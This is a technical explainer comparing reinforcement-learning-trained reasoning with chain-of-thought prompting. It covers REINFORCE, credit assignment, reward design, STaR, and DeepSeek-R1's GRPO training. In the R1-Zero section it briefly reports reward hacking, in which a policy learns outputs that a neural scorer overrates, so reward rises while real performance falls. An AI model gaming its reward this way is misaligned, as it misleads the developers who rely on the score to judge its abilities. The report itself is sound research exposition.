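# Rewarding useful thoughts: how reinforcement-trained reasoning differs from chain-of-thought prompting

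## How a thought can be prompted and how it can be rewarded

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for each token that could come next. A sampling program picks one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks a token that marks the end. Because the picks are random, asking the same question twice can produce two different replies. The network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probabilities, change only during training.

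Many models now write some reasoning before they answer. A thought is text that a model generates before its answer and that is not part of the answer. A step is one part of a thought, such as a sentence or a line of calculation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares how two models, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, respond to a request for a short poem about a goldfish. V3 writes the poem immediately. R1 first writes several paragraphs about bowls, verbs for swimming and a possible rhyme scheme, between tags that mark them as thinking. Thoughts on harder problems can run to thousands of tokens. Some products remove the thought before the output reaches the user, which makes it a hidden thought.

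Prompting and reinforcement learning are two ways to get a model to produce a thought. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user adds an instruction to reason first, or a few worked examples to copy, and the weights stay the same. In reinforcement learning, a training program has the model write many thoughts, scores the results, and adjusts the weights to make thoughts with better results more likely. After training, the model behaves differently even when the prompt is the same.

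### The model as a policy

Reinforcement learning has its own word for a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation: a policy. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, fits language models into this scheme by taking the prompt plus all tokens so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Write $p$ for the prompt, $z$ for the thought, $a$ for the answer and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with weights $\theta$. The probability of a whole output is then a product:

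$$\pi_\theta(z,a\mid p)=\pi_\theta(z\mid p)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid p,z)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid p,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the thought followed by those of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before position $t$. A thought can help through the factor $\pi_\theta(a\mid p,z)$, because the probability of each answer depends on the thought before it.

One sampled output, thought and answer together, is a rollout. A reward $R(z,a)$ is a number that scores it. Training aims to make the average reward as high as possible, an objective that Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, state as an expected value. Spelled out as a sum, it is

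$$J(\theta)=\sum_{p}d(p)\sum_{z,\,a}R(z,a)\;\pi_\theta(z,a\mid p)$$

where $d(p)$ is the chance of drawing prompt $p$ from the dataset. In words: draw a prompt, let the model write a thought and then an answer, score the result, and average over all the ways this could go. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $J$ is simply the model's success rate.

### From a score to a change in the weights

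Raising $J$ requires its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises it fastest. A program that compares an answer with 77 and returns 0 or 1 provides no gradient of its own. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced REINFORCE, a family of algorithms that find this direction using only samples and their scores. To derive the method, fix one prompt, let $y$ stand for the pair $(z,a)$, and assume that the reward does not itself depend on the weights.

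The expected reward is a sum over all possible outputs, $J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid p)\,R(y)$. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid p)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because it runs over every text the model could write. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, and therefore $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Substituting puts the probability back in front of each term and turns the sum into an average over the model's own outputs:

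$$\nabla J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid p)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid p)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid p)\big]$$

A few rollouts are enough to estimate an average. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the program needs only the token probabilities the network already computes.

One refinement remains. Take any number $b$ that does not depend on the sampled output. Its contribution to the gradient would be $b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid p)$, which is $b$ times the gradient of 1, since probabilities always sum to 1. That is zero. The program can therefore subtract $b$ from every reward without changing the average direction, and the update becomes

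$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\big(R(z,a)-b\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid p,y_{<t})$$

Here $b$ is the baseline, $R-b$ is the advantage, and $\eta$ is the step size. The update makes the sampled text more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, but it reduces noise. A training program sees only a few rollouts per prompt, and Lambert points out that estimates from small samples vary most when rewards are sparse, with every score either 0 or 1. A wrong answer scores 0, so without a baseline it doesn't change the weights, whereas with one, the update makes the text that led to it less likely. A common choice of baseline is the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt. Suppose four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. For the first, the other three average 1/3, so its advantage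 is +2/3. For the second, the others average 2/3, so its advantage is −2/3. The group-relative advantages used to train DeepSeek-R1 are closely related to this method.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe reinforcement training as a loop that samples prompts, has the model respond, labels the responses good or bad, and fine-tunes the model on the result. The update has the same form as supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given texts, except that the model wrote the texts itself and each one carries a weight. They also show that when rewards are 0 or 1, the choice of weights determines what the training optimizes. Plain REINFORCE optimizes the success rate, while imitating only the correct rollouts optimizes something close to the logarithm of that rate, which puts far more emphasis on questions the model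 rarely gets right. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such rescaling to the plain success rate.

This kind of reinforcement training works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. If the model never answers a question correctly, every rollout scores 0, every advantage is 0, and the weights do not change.

### Two thoughts, one prompt

Suppose that for some prompt a model has only two thoughts available. It writes thought A with probability 0.6, and A leads to a right answer 20% of the time. It writes thought B with probability 0.4, and B leads to a right answer 80% of the time. The expected success rate is

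$$0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.8=0.44$$

With a baseline of 0.44, A's average advantage is $0.20-0.44=-0.24$ and B's is $0.80-0.44=+0.36$, so training moves probability from A to B.

How fast B becomes more likely depends on the step size $\eta$. Suppose the model has one adjustable score for each thought and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Slides for a University of Edinburgh course derive the gradient for this case, called the gradient bandit algorithm. The gradient for each score is the option's probability times its advantage, which is $0.6\times(-0.24)=-0.144$ for A and $0.4\times0.36=+0.144$ for B. One step with $\eta=1$ raises the probability of B from 0.40 to about 0.47 and the success rate from 0.44 to 0.48. A second step raises B to about 0.55. If the answers that follow each thought stay as good or bad as they were, the success rate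 can approach 0.80 but not exceed it. In a real model the answers change too, because the same update also trains their tokens.

Repeating the same prompt leaves the untrained model's probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. A better prompt might make the model produce B more often, but the probabilities return to their old values without it.

A single rollout earns +0.56 if its answer is right and −0.44 if it is wrong; −0.24 and +0.36 are averages. In 12% of all rollouts, the model writes A and happens to get the right answer, so the update strengthens A. In another 8%, it writes B and gets the answer wrong, so the update weakens B. One rollout in five therefore pushes the model in the wrong direction, and the other four correct for it only when averaged over many prompts and samples.

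### Which tokens earned the score

With two ready-made thoughts, it is clear what the reward refers to. But a real thought is a long chain of tokens, and the reward is a single yes or no that arrives after the last one. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which tokens or steps were responsible for a result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, puts typical output length at about 500 tokens for school-level arithmetic problems and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 averages around 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition.

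As the update above shows, REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of every token by the same advantage. If a thought takes a wrong turn, notices the mistake, starts again and ends with the right answer, the wrong turn becomes more likely along with the recovery. If nine steps are sound and the tenth contains a slip, all ten become less likely. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter outputs. Averaged over endless rollouts, the update is correct, since the derivation holds for each token. A useless step turns up in successes and failures alike, so the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out. But the number of rollouts needed for this grows with the length of the thought.

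When a program checks the answer, it extracts the final number and ignores the rest, so no person or program has assessed which line of the thought mattered. Reading the thought would not settle the question either, because a line can look important and have no effect on what the model writes next. Zhang defines a step's effect more strictly, as the average difference in reward between continuing from the actual step and continuing from a substitute, with everything else kept the same. The result depends on the substitute. In the two-thought example, B is worth 0.60 when the alternative is A, but only 0.36 when the alternative is the model's usual mixture of A and B. Neither figure measures how B compares with no thought at all.

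Researchers have tried many ways to assign credit more precisely, and Zhang counts 56 core methods published between January 2024 and July 2026. Some train a second network to predict the remaining reward at each token, and others measure how a step changes the chance of success. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) studies models whose thoughts are not ordinary words. It gives the thought and the answer separate advantages, and scores a thought using several answers sampled after it. In the two-thought example, sampling several answers per thought would soon reveal A's lucky successes.

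### What the reward measures

So far the reward has been a right answer, but the update accepts any number, and what the number measures decides which thoughts survive.

The simplest thing to reward is a correct answer. If a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, it can add them in any way, and a program returns 1 if the final line contains 77 and 0 if it doesn't. For code, the program runs the model's function on known inputs. This is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert's textbook contrasts such tasks with a request to explain opportunity cost, where no program can check the reply.

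There the reward has to be a judge's opinion of the response. Usually the judge is another model, trained on pairs of responses that people have compared. It gives each response a score $r$, and the training fits the scores so that the chance of people preferring response 1 to response 2 is

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

A response that scores one point higher than another then has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The reward now measures what the judge prefers, and as long as the judge does not see the thought, the thought is rewarded only for its effect on the response.

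A reward can also be the probability of a known text. The dataset supplies a reference answer $a^\star$, the model writes a thought, and the program reads off how likely the model now finds that reference:

$$R=\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid p,z)$$

The model need not write an answer of its own, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues note. A thought that raises the probability of the reference from 1% to 10% gains about 2.3 on this scale, although a checker of sampled answers would still return 0 nine times out of ten. (Because this reward does depend on the weights, its gradient has an additional term.)

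All three of these score a thought by what follows it. The remaining option is to score the thought's own wording, such as whether a line of a proof looks valid to a grader, or whether the text is readable or free of some forbidden plan. Murphy observes that developers usually care about the final answer and not whether the thoughts before it are correct, partly because heuristic arguments are hard to judge. In the sum-of-primes example, if only the answer counts, a thought full of false starts earns the full reward as long as it ends in 77. A grader who reads the thought may mark it down, and may give good marks to a tidy one that ends in the wrong answer, 76.

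## Chain-of-thought prompting

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes a thought because a thought is a likely continuation of the text the user has added, and no score is involved.

In the few-shot form, the added text is a handful of solved problems. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two word problems. In the first, which comes with a solution, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so he has 11. In the second, which the model must solve, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. If the solution to Roger's problem gives only the number 11, the model answers 27, which is wrong. If the solution first works out how many balls are in the cans and ends with "5 + 6 = 11", the model also works in steps, writing that 23 − 20 leaves 3 and that "3 + 6 = 9", which is right. The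 apple question and the model's weights are the same in both cases.

The zero-shot form needs no solved problems. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added "Let's think step by step" after the question. After the model wrote its reasoning, they ran it again on the question, the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and took the answer from the output. One question asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be. When the model answered directly, it chose "child's room", which matched the answer key. With "Let's think step by step", it reasoned that a toy car is probably in a child's room and that a child's room is probably in a house, and it chose "house" instead.

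The phrase did much better on arithmetic. Kojima and colleagues list scores for both forms on GSM8K and MultiArith, two sets of school-level word problems. The models, PaLM and text-davinci-002, date from 2022, so the figures are out of date, but they show why the technique spread quickly.

| Model and test | Added text | Direct answers, % correct | With written steps, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
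| PaLM 540B, GSM8K | Eight solved problems | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| PaLM 540B, GSM8K | "Let's think step by step" | 12.5 | 43.0 |
| text-davinci-002, GSM8K | Eight solved problems | 15.6 | 48.7 |
| text-davinci-002, GSM8K | "Let's think step by step" | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| text-davinci-002, MultiArith | Eight solved problems | 33.8 | 93.0 |
| text-davinci-002, MultiArith | "Let's think step by step" | 17.7 | 78.7 |

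PaLM's 56.9% slightly exceeded the 55% scored by a GPT-3 model that was fine-tuned on such problems and used a second model to check its solutions. Wei and colleagues saw improvements only once models reached around 100 billion parameters (the weights of the network). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical thoughts and did worse than when they answered directly. The necessary size has shrunk since then, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), partly because developers now fine-tune models on chains of thought.

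### What a prompt changes

Write $c$ for the text the user adds. The probability of an output is then

$$\pi_\theta(z,a\mid c,p)=\pi_\theta(z\mid c,p)\;\pi_\theta(a\mid c,p,z)$$

The added text appears in both factors, so it can change which thoughts the model tends to write and which answers follow them.

In the two-thought example, suppose a good prompt shifts the probabilities of A and B from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.7. The success rate rises from 0.44 to $0.3\times0.2+0.7\times0.8=0.62$, as large a gain as several training steps would bring. But the results don't change the model. If A fails a thousand times in a row, the model will still write it with probability 0.3 the next time, whereas REINFORCE would have made it less likely after each failure.

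Kojima and colleagues examined the model's errors on MultiArith and found that it tended to reach the right answer, continue with unnecessary steps, and end on a wrong one. These failures did not make the model less likely to repeat the mistake. A user can paste a failed attempt into the next prompt and ask for a better one, but this only conditions the model on more text, and the correction is lost when that text is removed.

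### Why written steps help

One explanation is that a chain of thought gives the network more computation before it answers. The network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so to answer the apple question with a bare "9", it has to do all the arithmetic before producing that token. A thought of thirty tokens adds thirty passes through the network, and each pass can use the tokens that earlier passes produced.

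Wei and colleagues tested whether the additional passes alone are enough. They prompted models to write a row of dots before the answer, one for each character of the required equation. The dots gave the models more passes but no intermediate results to read, and accuracy was about the same as with direct answers. These models hadn't been trained to use dots, so the test doesn't rule out that dots could help after training. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) likewise presents evidence that a thought's content matters rather than its length.

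The other account is that steps divide an unfamiliar problem into familiar parts. A model has probably never seen the cafeteria problem, but its training text contains 23 − 20 and 3 + 6 many times. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), cited in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026), attribute step-by-step reasoning to the "locality of experience". Training text mostly shows closely related things together, so a model learns the short links between them well. A thought joins these links into a chain that no single document contained.

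Two further tests by Wei and colleagues are consistent with this account. When models wrote only an equation before the answer, they improved on problems of one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is itself hard. When the reasoning came after the answer, models did no better than when they answered directly. If worked examples helped only by making relevant knowledge easier to access, the order should not have mattered.

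The two accounts are compatible because a written result both stores the work already done and makes the next step smaller. Wei and colleagues also read 100 chains of thought by LaMDA, a model with 137 billion parameters. Of the 50 that ended in a right answer, 48 were sound throughout. Of the 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 23 were nearly correct, with a small error such as a miscalculation or one missing step.

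### Voting over several thoughts

If many failures are slips, a second attempt may well avoid them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 outputs for each question, discarded the thoughts and took the most common answer. With $m$ outputs and answers $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the rule is

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a]$$

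where $\mathbf{1}[a_i=a]$ is 1 if output $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% with a single thought to 74.4% with the vote. LaMDA's rose from 17.1% to 27.7%.

The method relies on wrong answers being more varied than right ones. The model in the two-thought example is right 44% of the time, so 40 samples contain about 18 right answers. If the other 22 are spread evenly over four different numbers, each gets about six votes at most, and the right answer wins. If the wrong answers are all the same, that answer usually wins, and taking more samples makes this more likely. Voting also cannot select an answer that the model never produces. UL2, a smaller model, scored 0% on joining the last letters of four words, whether it sampled one thought or forty.

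Voting selects an answer but does not change how the model thinks. After the vote, the model in the example still writes A 60% of the time, and the next question needs 40 samples again. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had given to its own output, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, almost the same as the plain vote, because the model gave good and bad thoughts nearly equal probabilities. A developer could fine-tune the model on the outputs whose answers won the vote, but that would use the vote as a reward.

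### Where written steps add little

The early successes came mostly from arithmetic and puzzles. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) examined how far they extend to other tasks. Its survey of three 2024 conferences found 110 papers that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Written steps added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories combined, the average rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. Sprague and colleagues do not count this as a success, because writing out steps uses extra computation that a user could have used to generate several direct answers instead.

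Their own experiments, with 14 models on 20 datasets, showed the same division. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K but were small or absent on questions about common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

Sprague and colleagues tested what the steps contribute by separating making a plan from carrying it out. For a word problem, the model first wrote the solution as a short Python program, then either answered straight from the program or worked through it line by line. For many models and datasets, most of the improvement over direct answers came from carrying out the plan. That supports the idea that a thought is useful as a place to keep intermediate results. But in most settings a Python interpreter or logic solver running the same plan did better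 still, which shows the limits of chain-of-thought prompting.

Open-ended requests are a harder case because they have no intermediate results to store. Sprague and colleagues asked models to plan a free-form response before writing it, showed a judge only the response, and found a mild improvement. In experiments on Thought Preference Optimization, a later training method, telling Llama-3-8B to think first lowered its win rate before that training began.

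### Models that already reason

Developers now train most leading models to reason before they answer, so asking them to do so may add nothing. Worked examples lost their value first. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with an instruction to reason step by step, both alone and with solved problems added. The examples did not reliably improve results in mathematics. They appeared to help on GSM8K because the grading software took the last number in the output as the answer, but the models put their answers in a box, and the examples taught them the format that the grader expected. In most settings, replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" caused little loss. Older and weaker models such as LLaMA2-7B still benefited from the examples.

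Results for code generation are less uniform. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models on 218 Python functions. Structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than they had helped GPT-3.5-Turbo, and sometimes lowered its score, but Qwen2.5 continued to gain substantially from solved examples. These models all predate 2025, and the study covers none with long built-in thoughts.

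Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared chain-of-thought prompting with built-in reasoning on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. On eight model configurations where nothing else prompted reasoning, a step-by-step prompt raised accuracy by 4.41 points, from 48.27% to 52.68%. Four other reasoning prompts raised it by 3.92 to 4.69 points, and the differences among the five were not statistically significant. On four configurations with built-in reasoning, none of these prompts changed accuracy by more than 0.51 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Turning on built-in reasoning raised accuracy by 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.

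The 0.51 measures what the *request* adds when the model was going to write a thought anyway, so it doesn't show that thoughts have become worthless. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, show that this problem affects even comparisons with supposedly direct answers. They tested 29 open models of up to 35 billion parameters, six larger ones and a commercial flagship, Qwen4-Max, with built-in reasoning switched off where possible. Many models wrote out their working even when asked for only the final answer. When the instruction forbade any working under any circumstances, the 29 models still ran past 16 tokens a third of the time. In a sample of these longer replies, more than 60% of those to mathematics questions contained a genuine reasoning step.

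Ariel and colleagues therefore built a second baseline. Their program started the model's reply with the opening of the answer box and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for a thought. On competition mathematics, Qwen4-Max scored 2.7 points higher with step-by-step prompting than when it was simply asked for an answer, and 16.0 points higher than when it was forced to answer at once. A user gains only the 2.7 points by adding the step-by-step phrase, but the 16.0-point difference is closer to the value of the thought itself. It is not an exact measure, because starting the reply for the model can disturb it in other ways.

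Changing the baseline also reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs of models. Preet and colleagues used a baseline that asked for only the answer letter, so their 4.41-point figure may understate what written steps contribute. Measuring that contribution is getting harder because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

Prompts can also suppress thoughts. Ariel and colleagues placed five example questions, with answers but no reasoning, before each GSM8K question. The share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and average accuracy fell by 5.67 points. The models' weights still contained the habit of reasoning, but the examples made the models less likely to use it.

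### When results change the prompt

A single prompt has no feedback, but people who try several prompts and keep the best one are plainly using results. Kojima and colleagues did so on a small scale with sixteen phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think step by step" gave 78.7%, the shorter "Let's think" 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." 18.8%, against 17.7% with no phrase at all. A program could run the same search over thousands of candidates, proposing new wordings and keeping those that score well. In mathematical terms, it would be looking for

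$$\max_{c}\;\sum_{p}d(p)\sum_{z,\,a}R(z,a)\;\pi_\theta(z,a\mid c,p)$$

This is the objective of reinforcement training, except that the search varies the text $c$ and holds the weights $\theta$ fixed. Prompt optimization therefore also learns from results, as the objection says, but it learns a piece of text rather than new weights, which makes a practical difference.

Without the phrase, text-davinci-002's score falls back to 17.7%. The phrase may not work well with other models, and Rudyk and colleagues conclude that developers have to adapt their prompts to each model family and generation.

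Prompting is also imprecise. A search over phrases gives each phrase one overall score and ends with the same text for every question. REINFORCE assigns credit crudely, but it acts on the thoughts themselves. If a model keeps writing after it has found the right answer, a user can add an instruction to stop, which the model may not follow. Training directly lowers the probability of the extra steps whenever they lead to wrong answers more often than stopping would.

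The most important difference is that a search with fixed weights, however long it runs, can only bring out behaviour that some prompt already elicits. Reinforcement training also starts from the model's existing thoughts, but each update changes the probabilities used to sample the next ones. A thought too rare to appear in the first thousand samples can later become common enough to be sampled and rewarded.

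Searching for better wordings also seems to help less than it used to. The scores of the six best phrases that Kojima and colleagues tried spanned 8.4 points. *ReasonLab* tested five reasoning prompts on newer models and different questions, and their scores were within 0.77 points of one another.

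## DeepSeek-R1 and rewards for correct answers

A developer with a set of questions and their answers can turn prompted thoughts into training data. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions. They showed the model ten solved examples and had it write a thought and an answer for each of 9,741 training questions. They then fine-tuned the model on only the outputs that ended in a correct answer. They had the fine-tuned model write new thoughts and repeated the cycle until the scores stopped rising. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original weights, so only the data improved from one round to the next.

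The method assumes that thoughts leading to right answers are better on average, and nobody checked the thoughts themselves. With five answer options, a pure guess passes the filter one time in five.

This procedure is close to REINFORCE. Set the reward to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and leave out the baseline:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,R(z,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z,a\mid p)$$

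This is an ordinary step of imitation when the answer is right, but when the answer is wrong it multiplies the gradient by zero, which has the same effect as deleting the output from the training set. In the two-thought example, 100 random rollouts contain about 12 in which A leads to a right answer and 32 in which B does, so B makes up 73% of what the filter keeps. If the model learns to write the two thoughts in those proportions, B makes up 91% of the next round's data. Failures are not penalized, so A becomes rarer only because the model imitates B more often.

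Zelikman and colleagues describe their method as an approximation to this update. It differs in that they took several gradient steps on the same batch of outputs and had the model write its most probable token at each position instead of drawing tokens at random. Always writing the most probable token reduces noise but narrows the search. In the two-thought example, the model would write A every time and never discover B.

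A question that the model always gets wrong adds nothing to the training set, and after a few rounds these questions matter most. The researchers marked the right answer to these questions in the prompt and asked the model for a thought that led to it. One question was where you put your grapes just before checking out. With "grocery cart" marked as correct, the model reasoned that the answer must be a place where groceries go before the checkout. The researchers then deleted the hint and trained the model on the thought as if the model had produced it without help.

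This step goes beyond REINFORCE because it samples the thought from $\pi_\theta(z\mid p,a^\star)$ instead of $\pi_\theta(z\mid p)$. The model can then learn a thought it would almost never have written without seeing the answer, which is useful when every ordinary rollout scores 0. The risk is that a model given the answer can write an argument that reaches it without justifying it.

GPT-J trained this way scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, 35.9 points more than with worked examples in the prompt and 12.5 more than after fine-tuning to answer directly. A fine-tuned model thirty times its size scored 73.0%. On addition, GPT-J solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums when prompted with worked examples. After sixteen rounds of training, it solved 89.5% of sums of mixed lengths.

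### Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) got its name in 2024. Lambert, who worked on the project that introduced the name, recalls that the team first planned to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. They changed the name because many tasks have no single correct answer to compare with. For example, a function can be written in many ways, and a set of tests can verify any of them.

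The best-known use of the method came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper that later appeared in *Nature*, describes two models. The researchers trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network of 671 billion parameters that had only learned to continue text. They gave it no examples to imitate because they suspected that human solutions would hold it back, since people usually leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to their solutions.

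The prompt told the model to reason first and then answer, and to put the two parts between separate pairs of tags. It gave no advice on how to reason. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts:

$$R=R_{\text{accuracy}}+R_{\text{format}}$$

A program computed the accuracy part of the reward by comparing final answers with reference answers in mathematics and by running tests on code. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. The format part rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning inside the tags.

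DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score the reasoning tasks, because in large training runs a policy tends to learn to produce outputs that such a scorer overrates. Guo and colleagues show a case of this problem, called reward hacking, from their later work on R1. When they trained against a model that scored helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

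Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. Each rollout could have up to 32,768 tokens at first and up to 65,536 after step 8,200. The run took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors. DeepSeek puts its cost at $202,000, not counting the base model.

### Group-relative policy optimization

The algorithm behind these updates first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Until then, most developers had used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished output. PPO uses this prediction as the baseline at each token. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory, and Guo and colleagues add that long thoughts make the final reward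 very hard to predict. The model may later contradict what it wrote in the first half of a thought, so that half is a poor guide to the result.

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model and compares each rollout with others for the same question. Take a group of $G$ rollouts, and write $\bar r$ for the mean of their rewards and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation. Rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$, then has the advantage

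$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Training then maximizes

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of rollout $i$ in tokens and

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid p,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid p,y_{i,<t})}$$

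The ratio $\rho$ is needed because the model changes during training on each batch. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 minibatches, with one update for each, so by the last update the policy that generated them, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, was 15 updates out of date. At the first update, $\rho$ equals 1 and the gradient of $\rho A$ is $A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, as in REINFORCE.

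The clip limits how much one batch can change the model. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.2, training would stop reinforcing a token with a positive advantage once it was 20% more likely than when the model wrote it. In the first reinforcement stage of R1, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, so a token had to become eleven times as likely before the limit applied. The researchers found that lower values cut off the gradient for many tokens and made the model worse.

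The last term, with weight $\beta$, penalizes drift from a reference policy. For each token, the penalty is $D=u-\log u-1$, where $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two policies give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to a small value, 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the policy could end up far from where it started.

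Suppose four rollouts for one question earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. The successful rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. STaR would train the model to imitate only the successful rollout, whereas GRPO also makes the three failures less likely. If all four rollouts had succeeded or all four had failed, the model would learn nothing from the group.

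Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. In a group of 16 with one success, that success gets +3.87. If 15 of the 16 succeed, each success gets only +0.26 and the lone failure gets −3.87. For large groups and a success rate $s$, the division turns the gradient of $s$ into the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{s}$, so training no longer maximizes the plain success rate. Davis and Recht see no special reason to prefer this rescaling.

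$A_i$ is the same for every token in a rollout. Suppose the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20. In the first rollout, it wrongly counts 1 as a prime, notices the error, starts over and reaches the correct answer, 77. In the second, it lists all eight primes correctly but makes a mistake in the last addition and answers 76. The false start gets +1.73, like every other token in the first rollout, and the correct list of primes gets −0.58 along with the rest of the second.

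The factor $1/|y_i|$ spreads each rollout's advantage over its length, so it penalizes each token of a failed 10,000-token thought a tenth as much as each token of a failed 1,000-token thought. The formula in the R1 paper uses one ratio for the whole output and has no such factor.

### What the training changed

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Both scores used the same chain-of-thought prompt, so the 62-point gain came from the change in the weights. Voting over several outputs raised the final score to 86.7%. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the easy levels soon reached 90–95%, and accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90% over the run.

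The thoughts grew longer throughout training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although length was not part of the reward. Guo and colleagues also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" and found five to seven times as many as at the start, though part of that rise may simply be due to the longer thoughts. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. In one often-quoted thought, an intermediate version of the model was squaring both sides of an equation when it stopped, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and started again.

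The researchers interpret the model's growing use of "wait" as a sign that it was learning new ways to reason. But they also doubled the limit on response length at step 8,200, and they attribute a jump in accuracy and response length at that point to the higher limit. Having more room to reconsider may therefore have mattered as much as any change in strategy.

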